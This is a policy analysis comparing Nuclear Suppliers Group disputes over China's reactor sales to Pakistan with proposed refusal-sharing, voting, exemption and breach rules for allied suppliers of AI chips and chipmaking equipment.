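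Objections to China's sales continued for several years. At the Seattle Plenary in June 2012, "a number of countries asked questions and expressed concerns", but China showed no sign of reconsidering, diplomats told Reuters (NDTV, 2012). A year later in Prague, the members adopted 28 amendments to their lists and issued a public statement that did not mention Pakistan. *China building N-plants in Pak inconsistent with NGS rules* (Jha, 2015) reports that in May 2015 Thomas Countryman, the American assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, said the members had agreed to exempt plants that China had already started, but "there was not agreement that that was an open-ended clause". Washington had raised the sales with Beijing in bilateral meetings.

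The public record is thin after 2016. *China Constructs Nuclear Reactor in Pakistan* (Huang, 2023), a short item in the Arms Control Association's magazine when work began on Chashma 5, noted serious concerns but reported no new protest. The IAEA's board approved safeguards for Chashma 5 unanimously, but that does not mean the governments on it, which always include the United States, accepted the sale. Washington had voted for safeguards in 2011 while opposing the sale of Chashma 3 and 4. NSG members may still complain at closed Plenaries. But an objection that China has ignored for fifteen years does it very little harm, and governments have other things to raise with Beijing.

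### How Pakistan and India used the sales

Pakistan presents each approval as an endorsement. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) said that the board's vote on Chashma 5 reflected the world's "continued confidence" in its adherence to non-proliferation obligations. Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan’s application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026) notes that Pakistan was on the board that year.

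The next day, 5 March 2026, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) attacked a new agreement for Canada to supply India with uranium. It called the deal "yet another country-specific exception" and asked for criteria that would apply equally to every state outside the NPT. That is a reasonable demand, though Pakistan's own reactors rest on an exception that only one supplier, China, claims. Pakistan wants an exemption like India's, which the whole group approved, and has evidently not tried to turn China's claim into a general right. Hibbs suggested in 2013 that the Karachi deal might be meant to press the group to grant Pakistan such an exemption. Pakistan now has the Karachi reactors, but the group has not granted the exemption.

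Indian critics used the sales mainly as an argument against China. In 2016 China opposed India's entry to the NSG because India was outside the NPT, while it was building two reactors for Pakistan, which was also outside the NPT. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since membership and supply come under different rules, but the contrast is easy to criticize in the press. In *Chinese grandfathering*, Pai argued that Beijing could have asked the group for an exemption but chose not to, because openly defying the rules showed that nobody could stop it. He still advised India not to be provoked.

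The Indian government was more restrained. India sat on the IAEA board that unanimously approved safeguards for Chashma 3 and 4 in 2011, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors*. India imports reactors under safeguards that cover only its civil plants, so it had good reason not to oppose similar safeguards for Pakistan.

### What the no-undercut commitment could have caught

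The no-undercut commitment did not apply to these sales, because reactors are Trigger List goods. No other member is known to have received a licence application for a reactor in Pakistan, let alone refused one and notified the rest. Pakistani officials who knew about the full-scope safeguards condition had no reason to ask a French or Russian company for a reactor it could not sell. If a rule is clear enough to stop buyers from applying, other suppliers have no refusals to check.

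If the no-undercut commitment had covered reactors, and Russia had refused to sell Pakistan one in 2012 and sent a denial notice, China would have had to consult Russia before licensing Karachi 2. Chinese officials would have perhaps explained their view of the 1986 agreement, and then approved the sale. Russia could not have told them anything new about the buyer, since everybody already knew about Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

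The no-undercut commitment could have more effect on smaller purchases. Suppose a German firm applies to sell Pakistan's atomic energy commission a batch of corrosion-resistant pressure gauges, which are on the dual-use list because enrichment plants need them. The commission says they are for Chashma. German officials doubt it, refuse the licence and notify the group. If the commission then orders the same gauges from a Chinese firm, a Chinese licensing officer who searches the database will find the German refusal and should consult Berlin before approving the sale. Purchases like this are the only plausible way the power stations could serve as cover for the weapons programme, and the system has a chance of working on them if the officer checks the database and the Chinese government wants such cases found.

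For the reactor sales, NSG members needed early notice of China's plans more than a record of refusals. A supplier that uses the safety exception in paragraph 4(b) should inform the others before it decides, but paragraph 4(c), which covers old agreements, has no such requirement. The public first heard of a deal for a 1,000-megawatt reactor from a Washington news report in March 2013, and other members may have heard of it the same way.

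## Sharing refusals among suppliers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Countries that supply AI chips and chipmaking equipment have no shared database of refusals like the NSG's. As of late 2026, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and several partners restrict sales to China, mainly to limit its supply of the most powerful chips. But each acts under its own law, and no published agreement requires them to consult each other about orders that one of them has refused.

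### Which governments can refuse what

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese and American firms make many of the other machines in a chip factory, and German firms supply parts and chemicals.

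CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a think-tank comparison of laws up to early 2025, shows that allied governments have much less legal authority to control exports than the United States does.

| Government | Can it list goods that the international regimes don't? | Can it block named buyers? | Which uses or services can it control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including many foreign-made goods that rely on American technology | Yes, including Huawei and other Chinese chip firms | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, and production of advanced chips in China |
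| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, on grounds of public security or human rights | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Japan | Yes; it listed 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 | Only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but less broadly than the United States | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses; other laws limit transfers of chip technology to China |

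At that time, no ally had publicly blocked Chinese AI or chip companies by name. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it listed Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

These differences matter because a refusal notice helps a government only when it has a licence application to decide. Suppose the United States refuses to license a machine because the buyer is Huawei, but German law requires no licence for that machine. A German seller would not apply for one, so no German official would look for the notice. The suppliers would need a common list of chips and machines that require a licence before a shared database of refusals could do much.

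### What governments already tell each other

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already report some refusals, which makes it the obvious place to share them, but Washington wrote its AI chip controls outside Wassenaar's lists. Adding an item to those lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years even when things go well, according to CSIS. Some members now coordinate controls without Russia, an informal practice that diplomats call "Wassenaar minus one", but they have not published any requirement to report refusals.

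The European Union's duty to consult already covers some of these goods, because in September 2025 the EU added some advanced computing chips and several kinds of chipmaking machine to its common list. The United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are outside that system.

The United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment in January 2023, but the three governments never published its terms, so outsiders do not know whether they notify each other of refusals. In October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements promising to align with American export controls and to keep their companies from "backfilling", or taking sales that American firms have had to give up. The backfilling promise is stricter than the nuclear no-undercut commitment, which requires only consultation, but it does not protect refusals by Malaysia or Cambodia.

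Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, includes several of the main chip suppliers. Its founding declaration lists protecting sensitive technology among its shared aims, but does not oblige members to report a refusal or to consult before approving a sale. They might do so privately.

### How the United States reversed its own refusals

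The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant a ban. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. Exporters had to identify the final users, including remote users. The chips had to pass through a laboratory in the United States, which let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories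 would make that year.

Far fewer arrived, largely because China restricted imports. In July, more buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent entered China in August under Chinese import licences. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

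Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

Two days later a new American rule tightening controls took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau once called BXA, said the rule would stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. With some exceptions, exporters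 also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

More changes may follow. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested selling China Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are outdated.

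The nuclear rule would not have slowed the January decision, because it requires an NSG member to consult the government that refused a sale, and here the United States had made the refusal itself. A supplier country can always reverse its own refusal, and when it designs most of the world's leading chips, its reversal largely determines what the buyer can get.

The decision also reduced the value of other governments' refusals. The Dutch withhold ASML's best machines partly so that China cannot make chips like the H200 in quantity. If China can buy the chips, the Dutch have given up sales for less benefit. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, objected to this in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), saying American policy "doesn't make any sense". A no-undercut rule would not cover this conflict, because a chip and a lithography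 machine are not essentially identical.

Consultation also requires that officials have time to consider objections. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the head of the export control bureau pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If so, an objection from the Dutch or Japanese government would have had little chance of changing a licence.

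### What a chip refusal notice would record

A denial notice for AI chips should contain more information than the NSG's public documents require, because buyers can split their orders, move the chips after delivery or rent them out.

| Entry | What the refusing government would record | Why another government needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Chip model, computing speed and memory speed | To compare different chips that could do the same work |
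| Quantity | Number of chips and their combined performance | To see when several small orders replace a large one |
| End user | Who would use the computing, and at which site | To look past resellers and landlords |
| Owner's home country | The ultimate parent company and where it has its headquarters | To connect subsidiaries abroad |
| Intermediaries | Resellers, shippers and data-centre operators | To recognise the same go-between in another order |
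| Ground for refusal | A short category, such as military user or likely resale | To judge whether the concern applies to the new order |
| Dates | Date of the decision and expiry after 18 months unless renewed | To clear out suspicions about obsolete chips |

American licensing rules measure chip speed as total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of calculations per second with their numerical precision. The cut-off in the November rule is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). One H200 therefore has a TPP of about 16,000.

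Combined TPP is a better measure than a count of chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, has about a sixth of the H200's power. At that ratio, 240,000 H20s have about the same raw power as 40,000 H200s, though linking that many chips wastes some of it. Memory speed needs its own entry because running a finished model often depends on it more than on calculation speed.

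Collecting the ownership details should be feasible, since the November rule already requires suppliers to ask for them. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the American authorities presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The notice can leave out the price, because other governments don't need it to spot a match and their own chip companies would want to see it.

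A government that plans to reverse a refusal, or a whole policy of refusing, should also warn the others 30 days ahead. Before the American decision of January 2026, such a warning would have given the Netherlands and Japan time to ask for something in return or to reconsider their own restrictions, though it could not have prevented the decision.

### Eight orders of 5,000 chips

Two orders should count as the same if they would give the same user a comparable amount of computing power, regardless of which chip is ordered or who signs the contract. To apply this test, a licensing officer has to add the new order to earlier ones. Members could agree, for example, to consult the refusing government once orders for a refused user reach half the refused amount within a year.

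In a hypothetical case, Country A refuses to license the export of 40,000 H200s, or about 640 million TPP, to a cloud company that it suspects of working for a military laboratory. Over the next six months, four other members receive eight orders of 5,000 chips each. Three come from the company, three from its subsidiaries, and two from an independent data-centre operator abroad that intends to rent the chips to the company.

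An officer who considers one order at a time sees an eighth of the refused amount and can reasonably treat it as a different sale. If all eight do so, the company gets the use of all 40,000 chips. The table shows how the total grows depending on what the members add up.

| Order | Member | Buyer | Total by buyer's name | Total by owner | Total by end user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | The company | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
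| 2 | C | Data-centre operator | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | D | Subsidiary | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | E | Data-centre operator | 5,000 | 10,000 | **20,000** |
| 5 | C | The company | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 6 | B | Subsidiary | 10,000 | **20,000** | 30,000 |
| 7 | D | Subsidiary | 10,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| 8 | E | The company | 15,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

If members search only for the company's name, the total stops at 15,000 and nobody has to consult A. If they also count its subsidiaries, the total reaches 20,000 at the sixth order, when members may already have licensed 25,000 chips. If they count everyone who buys on the company's behalf, the total reaches 20,000 at the fourth order, and member E has to consult A when members have licensed at most 15,000 chips.

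E could still approve the order after hearing A's evidence, but its approval should cover only those 5,000 chips, so that later orders still need consultation. Under the NSG's clause, one approval releases every other member, which here would let through the remaining four orders.

To keep a running total, governments have to share more than refusals. From A's notice alone, E would learn about the refused 40,000 chips but not about the orders in B, C and D. While the notice is active, members would have to log every order for a refused user as soon as the application arrives. If they waited until approval, the buyer could place all eight orders in the same week, before any were logged.

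The alternative is to lower the threshold for each order. Several experts consulted by Tang and Tran pointed out that if a user can split a sensitive job across about ten clusters of chips, the limit on each cluster has to be about ten times lower to work. A limit that low would also restrict universities and start-ups. A running total can avoid this because it starts only after a refusal.

The November rule uses part of this approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up computing across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators would use about 11.2 million TPP at each site, apparently below the limit, but 7,000 chips in all.

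As with nuclear goods, orders through a shell company that no government has connected to the buyer would still escape the count.

### Notices for chipmaking machines

Refusal notices for chipmaking machines should differ from those for chips. A factory buys only a handful of lithography machines and keeps them for decades, so officials learn less from the number of machines than from which factory is ordering them and what chips it makes. The factory also needs etching and deposition machines from other countries, so a Dutch refusal to export lithography machines should prompt Japan to review the same factory's orders for those other machines.

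The notice should also cover repairs, spare parts and software updates. Chinese factories have at least 340 machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than EUV, according to one estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). That is more than double the number at the end of 2023. Some of these machines already make advanced chips. Refusing to sell new machines does not affect the ones already installed, but refusing to service them might.

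### What carries over from nuclear trade

The small number of suppliers makes refusals easier to share. An agreement among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany would cover most of the advanced chips and machines that China cannot make for itself, with far fewer members than the NSG's 48. AI chips are also dual-use goods, like the machine tools the NSG controls. The same H200 chip can be used to recommend videos or to help design weapons, so officials have to judge the buyer.

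Suppliers have a clear incentive to sell to China, whose share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments announced new restrictions months before they enforced them. In June and July of that year, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

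The suppliers also disagree about how dangerous the buyer is. European governments worry more about Russia than about China. In the incentive model for nuclear suppliers, that kind of disagreement was enough to end joint refusal.

### What does not carry over

AI chips become outdated quickly. Nvidia's newest chips are already two generations ahead of the H200, while a flow-forming machine that could make centrifuge parts in 1992 can still make them today. Without an expiry date, a denial notice for chips would soon restrict goods that hardly matter. But a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so the notice should expire for small orders and remain in force for very large ones.

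Buyers can also use chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, when American controls closed off direct sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there could rent computing to Chinese firms. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls, a position WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts with the November rule. The department now says its 2023 rules already covered such sales.

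Allied governments mostly lack the power to control such rentals, since their controls on services cover only weapons. They can still refuse to send hardware to the data centre. The November rule also applies when an operator starts serving a restricted customer after the chips arrive (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A refusal system would need a similar provision. Otherwise, a restricted buyer could let an innocent company import the chips and later become its customer.

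AI has no equivalent of IAEA safeguards, since no international body checks what a data centre computes. Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in. According to Tang and Tran, early versions of such location checks are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Shared refusals therefore matter more for chips than for reactors, because a chip supplier has no test like full-scope safeguards to rely on.

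The biggest difference from the nuclear case is that China is the main buyer, a rival producer and a government that can refuse the goods itself. Pakistan wanted every reactor it could get, whereas Beijing held up hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had licensed and reportedly made some firms buy Chinese chips as well. Advanced chips are still harder to make in China, where older lithography tools mean that only about 40 per cent of those on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80. But Chinese toolmakers raised their share of equipment sales in China from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and each refusal to sell to China leaves them more of the market.

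### Who wants allied coordination, and who doubts it

CSIS argues for coordination because the United States does not control every stage of production, so China can buy from others what American firms may not sell. Its best evidence is the surge of equipment purchases in 2023, but that surge happened because governments moved slowly after agreeing, and a refusal notice would not have fixed the delay.

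Park (2026) adds in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the costs of controls fall unevenly and that Washington should offset them for allies whose firms depend on Chinese customers. Offsetting the costs fits those allies' incentives better than appealing to unity. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent the year before, and no American programme makes up the difference.

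Some doubt that hardware controls work, however well governments coordinate them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly competitive models with limited computing power. The evidence of smuggling is strong, but DeepSeek's success proves less. The company reportedly trained earlier models on Nvidia chips that it stockpiled before the controls, and its R1 model on chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its success could therefore support stricter controls as easily as weaker ones. Chatham House still favours coordination, but across several layers, including cloud access to advanced models.

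ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers' rising market share is consistent with his argument. The increase doesn't prove him right, because Beijing was promoting its chip industry before the controls began and would have continued without them.

The dispute has become urgent because of the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in early December 2026. It would give allies 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment comparable to America's. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to certain foreign-made machines and to servicing at designated Chinese factories (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch foreign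 minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was working to stop the bill. A Dutch spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".

The bill's supporters are right that without a deadline, allies may keep selling for years. But a system for sharing refusals depends on officials volunteering what they know about a buyer. If Washington overrode Dutch licensing decisions, Dutch officials would have less reason to share their suspicions with it.

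## Choosing voting, exemption and breach rules for AI suppliers

If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany drafted a supplier agreement for AI chips and chipmaking equipment, they would have to decide how to vote, how to treat deals a member signed before joining, and what to do when a member breaks the rules. Published proposals mostly discuss who should belong and which goods to control, so the exemption clauses, vote thresholds and breach procedures in this section are illustrations drawn from the nuclear cases, not anyone's official proposal.

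### CoCom's veto over exports

CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, had stricter rules than any supplier group today. The United States and eight Western European governments set it up by January 1950, and it never had more than 17 members. Like the NSG, it had no binding agreement and changed its lists by consensus (Casey, *Export Controls—International Coordination*, 2023). But a CoCom member could not license a product for a country if another member had refused to, whereas the NSG asks only for consultation. A member that wanted to sell the most advanced goods to the Soviet bloc or China also had to request a "general exception", which any other member could veto.

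CoCom applied this rule to computers by speed. According to a 1985 press report in Tech Insider's *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a machine with a processing data rate of 48 million or more needed the approval of all 15 members. Machines rated from 28 million up to 48 million went through a 30-day procedure. AI suppliers could set two similar thresholds based on the combined performance of the chips in an order. An order between the thresholds would go ahead unless a member objected within 30 days, and only orders above the higher one would need every member's agreement.

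Other members noticed that the United States requested the most exceptions and also vetoed the most. William Root, an American official who had resigned partly over export control strategy, complained in Tech Insider's *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* that Washington's tactics in the committee were eroding its credibility. He said they also weakened discipline among members, whose compliance with the nonbinding agreements was voluntary.

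CoCom lasted 44 years, mainly because its members saw the Soviet Union as a military threat. Even so, they agreed on a very broad embargo for only a few years after the Korean War began, and by the mid-1950s the Europeans were pressing to shorten the lists. Secrecy also helped because CoCom never published its lists, so European governments could take part without defending the embargo at home or provoking Moscow. When the threat disappeared, the members lost interest, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

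AI suppliers would probably not accept such a veto. James Lewis, in CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, argues that countries will not sign a binding agreement or give the United States CoCom-style veto powers. Washington would also have reason to refuse, because a veto that applied to everyone would have let the Dutch or Japanese government block its January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales to China.

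### Wassenaar since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Wassenaar members can't veto each other's exports, but any of the 42, including Russia, can block a change to the control lists. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, is a weak source, but it reports that members did not accept a variety of proposed list changes in 2022 and 2023. Members negotiate in private, so outsiders can't tell how many of those proposals Russia alone stopped.

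William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, writes in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that Russia's membership has made consensus on anything "virtually impossible". He adds that Wassenaar would be too slow for chips even if Russia left, because it takes decisions at one plenary a year after long preparation.

Members have responded by adopting controls on their own. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* lists several from 2024. France controlled quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February, Britain followed in March and Canada in June, and the Netherlands and Japan extended their controls in September. The paper's list somewhat overstates the break with Wassenaar, because it includes an update that only brought the EU's common control list into line with the international regimes.

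On 6 September 2024 the United States linked these national controls through a licence exception, which lets American firms send 24 controlled technologies to countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence each time. Eleven countries had adopted or announced such controls, though not all of them qualified for every technology. The arrangement didn't require a vote, so Russia couldn't block it. The drawback is that Washington alone decides whether another country's controls are equivalent. Companies also have to follow rules that differ between countries, and the main Finnish employers' association has complained about this.

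Expelling Russia would be harder than working around it. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and a proposal to create one would need Russia's consent. Reinsch expects other members to oppose expulsion too, so the result would be "minus three or four" members instead of minus one. The CSIS paper cites the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela in 2016, as one of the few groups to have removed a member.

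### CSIS's proposals for a new regime

CSIS has published several designs, which differ on who should belong. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* most resembles an NSG for chips, and was written by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige after the American controls of October 2022. It proposes a coalition that includes Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have large chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar. Members would share export control information, give advance notice of exports and check end users together. Advance notice goes further than the NSG's denial notifications, because members would hear about sales that a government intends to approve.

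Reinsch prefers "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that make it. Liza Tobin, a former White House official, made a similar case in Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022). In *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, Benson and Mouradian compare five options and choose a regime that would also screen investments and coordinate industrial strategy, though they admit the choice has "conspicuous drawbacks".

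The objections to a new regime are mostly about China and national law:

- Many countries base their export laws on Wassenaar's lists, so replacing Wassenaar could leave gaps in those laws. This counts against abolishing Wassenaar but not against adding a smaller group beside it.
- European governments worry that controls aimed openly at China would provoke Beijing and damage their trade.
- Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and Emily Weinstein called for a regime led by "techno-democracies" (Wolf and Weinstein (2022)). A critic writing for China-US Focus doubts that a group modelled on CoCom is feasible, because China's economy is tied to those of America's allies in a way that the Soviet economy never was.
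- Lewis argues that partners need a problem in common and that preserving American dominance in technology is not one. He thinks China's theft of intellectual property and its economic coercion would make a better case.

The last two objections are the most serious, because the choice of voting rule can't remove them. Governments that disagree about the danger will block one another under consensus and ignore one another under majority voting. Benson and Mouradian's wider design also has a practical drawback, since each added subject gives some member another reason to object, although it also gives negotiators more to trade.

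The best evidence for small groups is the January 2023 understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls it a political success because the three governments agreed on joint controls in peacetime without going through any of the regimes. But Japan and the Netherlands never fully matched the American rules. For example, they did not stop their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

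### Four ways to vote

The table compares four rules for a group of six. It assumes, as in the earlier calculation for the NSG, that each member independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 95 per cent. The last column assumes that one member will never accept.

| Rule | Chance of passing | Chance with one determined opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all six | 74% | 0 |
| Consensus without the accused member | 77% | 77% if the opponent is the accused, otherwise 0 |
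| Four votes out of six | Over 99% | 98% |
| Agreement among the makers of the item (two, in this case) | 90% | 90% if the opponent doesn't make it, otherwise 0 |

An outvoted government could keep issuing licences under its own law, as NSG members can, so majority voting would be weaker in practice than it looks in the table. Outvoting the Netherlands on EUV machines, for example, would achieve nothing, because no other member makes them. New controls therefore need the agreement of the members that make the item, whatever the formal rule. Members that don't make it could vote on whether to support the control by refusing to sell substitutes.

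Excluding the accused member from the consensus would probably not have let the NSG find Russia or China in breach, because any one of the other members could still have blocked the finding. In the Tarapur dispute, Belarus did not join the criticism of Russia and could have blocked a finding against it. In the Chashma dispute, Germany accepted China's account of the 2003 agreement.

A qualified majority of the other members solves this. The 32 governments that condemned the Tarapur sale were 84 per cent of the 38 members other than Russia, so the finding would have passed under a four-fifths rule even with absent members counted against it. In a group of six, the same threshold would require four of the other five.

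The six suppliers could therefore use different rules for different decisions. New controls would need the agreement of every government whose firms make the item. Finding a member in breach would need the votes of four of the five members not accused. A two-thirds vote would be enough to choose a chair or set a deadline, since neither requires a member to refuse a sale. The rule for exemptions is the hardest to choose, because a single veto would let one government hold up a harmless sale for unrelated reasons, while a low threshold could let several sellers excuse one another. Requiring five votes out of six would give some protection against both.

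### Two exemption clauses and one large chip deal

Each supplier will already have made promises to buyers when the agreement starts, and it will ask to keep them. A generous exemption could be a single sentence:

> A member may license any export under an agreement that it made with the recipient country before joining.

A narrower one would list the deals:

> A member may license the exports listed in its schedule. Each entry names the contract, exporter, end user and site, and sets a maximum combined performance and a final delivery date. The schedule closes on the day the member applies to join. All other exports follow the normal rules.

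A large multi-year deal, like those that American companies and officials announced with Gulf states in 2025, shows how much the two clauses differ. The quantities in this example are invented. In 2025 Country S and a Gulf state sign a framework agreement to cooperate on AI data centres, with no limit and no end date. Early in 2026 a company in S signs a contract under it for 300,000 chips as powerful as the H200, with 100,000 to be delivered each year until the end of 2028. S applies to join the supplier agreement later in 2026 and becomes a member in January 2027, when 200,000 chips are still due. The supplier agreement requires members to consult one another before licensing very large orders.

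The buyer then asks for newer chips, and later for many more of them. The table gives the size of each order as the number of H200s with the same computing power.

| Order | Exempt under the framework clause | Exempt under the schedule clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 delivery: 100,000 chips, as agreed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2028 delivery: 100,000 chips, switched to a model three times as powerful | 300,000 | 100,000 |
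| New contract in 2029: 400,000 of the newer model | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| New contract in 2032: 500,000 chips, each eight times as powerful as an H200 | 4,000,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5,600,000** | **200,000** |

The framework clause exempts 28 times as much, and the ratio would grow with every new contract. Read this way, China's 1986 agreement with Pakistan would exempt every reactor China ever sells there. The problem is worse for chips, because a 2032 reactor is about as useful as a 2012 one, but each new generation of chips lets an old promise cover much more computing.

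Under the schedule clause, S could still sell the rest and would only have to consult the other members first. The limit has to be on combined performance (about 3.2 billion TPP for 200,000 H200s), because a limit on the number of chips would let the buyer switch to the faster model and get three times as much performance in 2028. With the performance limit, about 33,000 of the newer chips would be exempt that year. If the 2028 shipment slipped into 2029, it would lose its exemption, so S could not keep an old contract open by delivering slowly.

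The schedule closes when S applies to join, not when it joins, because China signed the Chashma 2 deal after applying to join the NSG but before becoming a member. Under this cut-off, China would have had to ask the other members for an exemption.

A supplier might reasonably object to the schedule clause because it has to show its contracts to the governments of competing firms. The Gulf state could complain that it paid for power stations and buildings because the framework had led it to expect a second and third contract. Members could partly meet these objections by letting S list a fixed option for further chips, with its own quantity and date, and leave out prices. They could also exempt replacements for broken chips up to, say, 5 per cent of the listed total. But an option with no limit would have the same effect as the framework clause. If the supplier insists on one, the other members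 should decide before admission whether having S in the group is worth accepting it.

### What happens after a breach

Members could respond to a breach with silence, as the NSG in effect did. The accused government then stays in the group and keeps reporting refusals and answering questions about other buyers. Russia stayed after Tarapur, and China stayed after Chashma. But every other member also learns what it can get away with. CoCom's history suggests that this matters, because a nonbinding arrangement depends on its members' willingness to follow it.

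A finding made without the accused member would at least settle what the rule means for the next case. Such findings would work better if members had to produce evidence. A member that relied on an old contract would have 60 days to show it to the others in confidence. If it refused, they could assume that the contract did not support its claim. Under this rule, China could not have cited a 2003 agreement for years without showing it to anyone. After finding a breach, the members could suspend the offending government's access to denial notices and its vote on exemptions until it complied.

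The weakness of this procedure is political. The member most likely to make a disputed sale of AI chips is the United States, which designs the leading ones. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on it for their defence and would be reluctant to vote against it, so some breaches would go without a finding even though the rule allowed one.

Automatic release avoids the vote. If a member makes a forbidden sale, the others may immediately make the same sale to the same buyer. In the earlier model of two suppliers, a supplier gained from undercutting only while the other held back. If the release came quickly enough for the second supplier to share the order, the first would not be better off undercutting even once, unless it cared little about the danger.

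Releasing the other members after a breach can also make the damage much larger. Suppose one member sells 40,000 chips to a military laboratory without consulting anyone. If each of the other five may then sell the same number, the laboratory could end up with 240,000. A shared limit of 40,000 for all five would hold the total to 80,000, which is still twice the original sale. The governments most likely to use their release would be those that had always wanted the business and would welcome the breach, since a government that thought the laboratory dangerous would not want to sell to it.

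Releasing other members from their commitments also does nothing against a supplier without competitors. If the United States breaks the agreement by selling its best chips, no other member has comparable chips to sell. The release would have to cover different goods. For example, the Netherlands could then resume sales of certain lithography machines to the country that received the chips. This would give the Dutch something to bargain with, but a lithography machine stays useful far longer than a chip, so the penalty could do more lasting harm than the breach.

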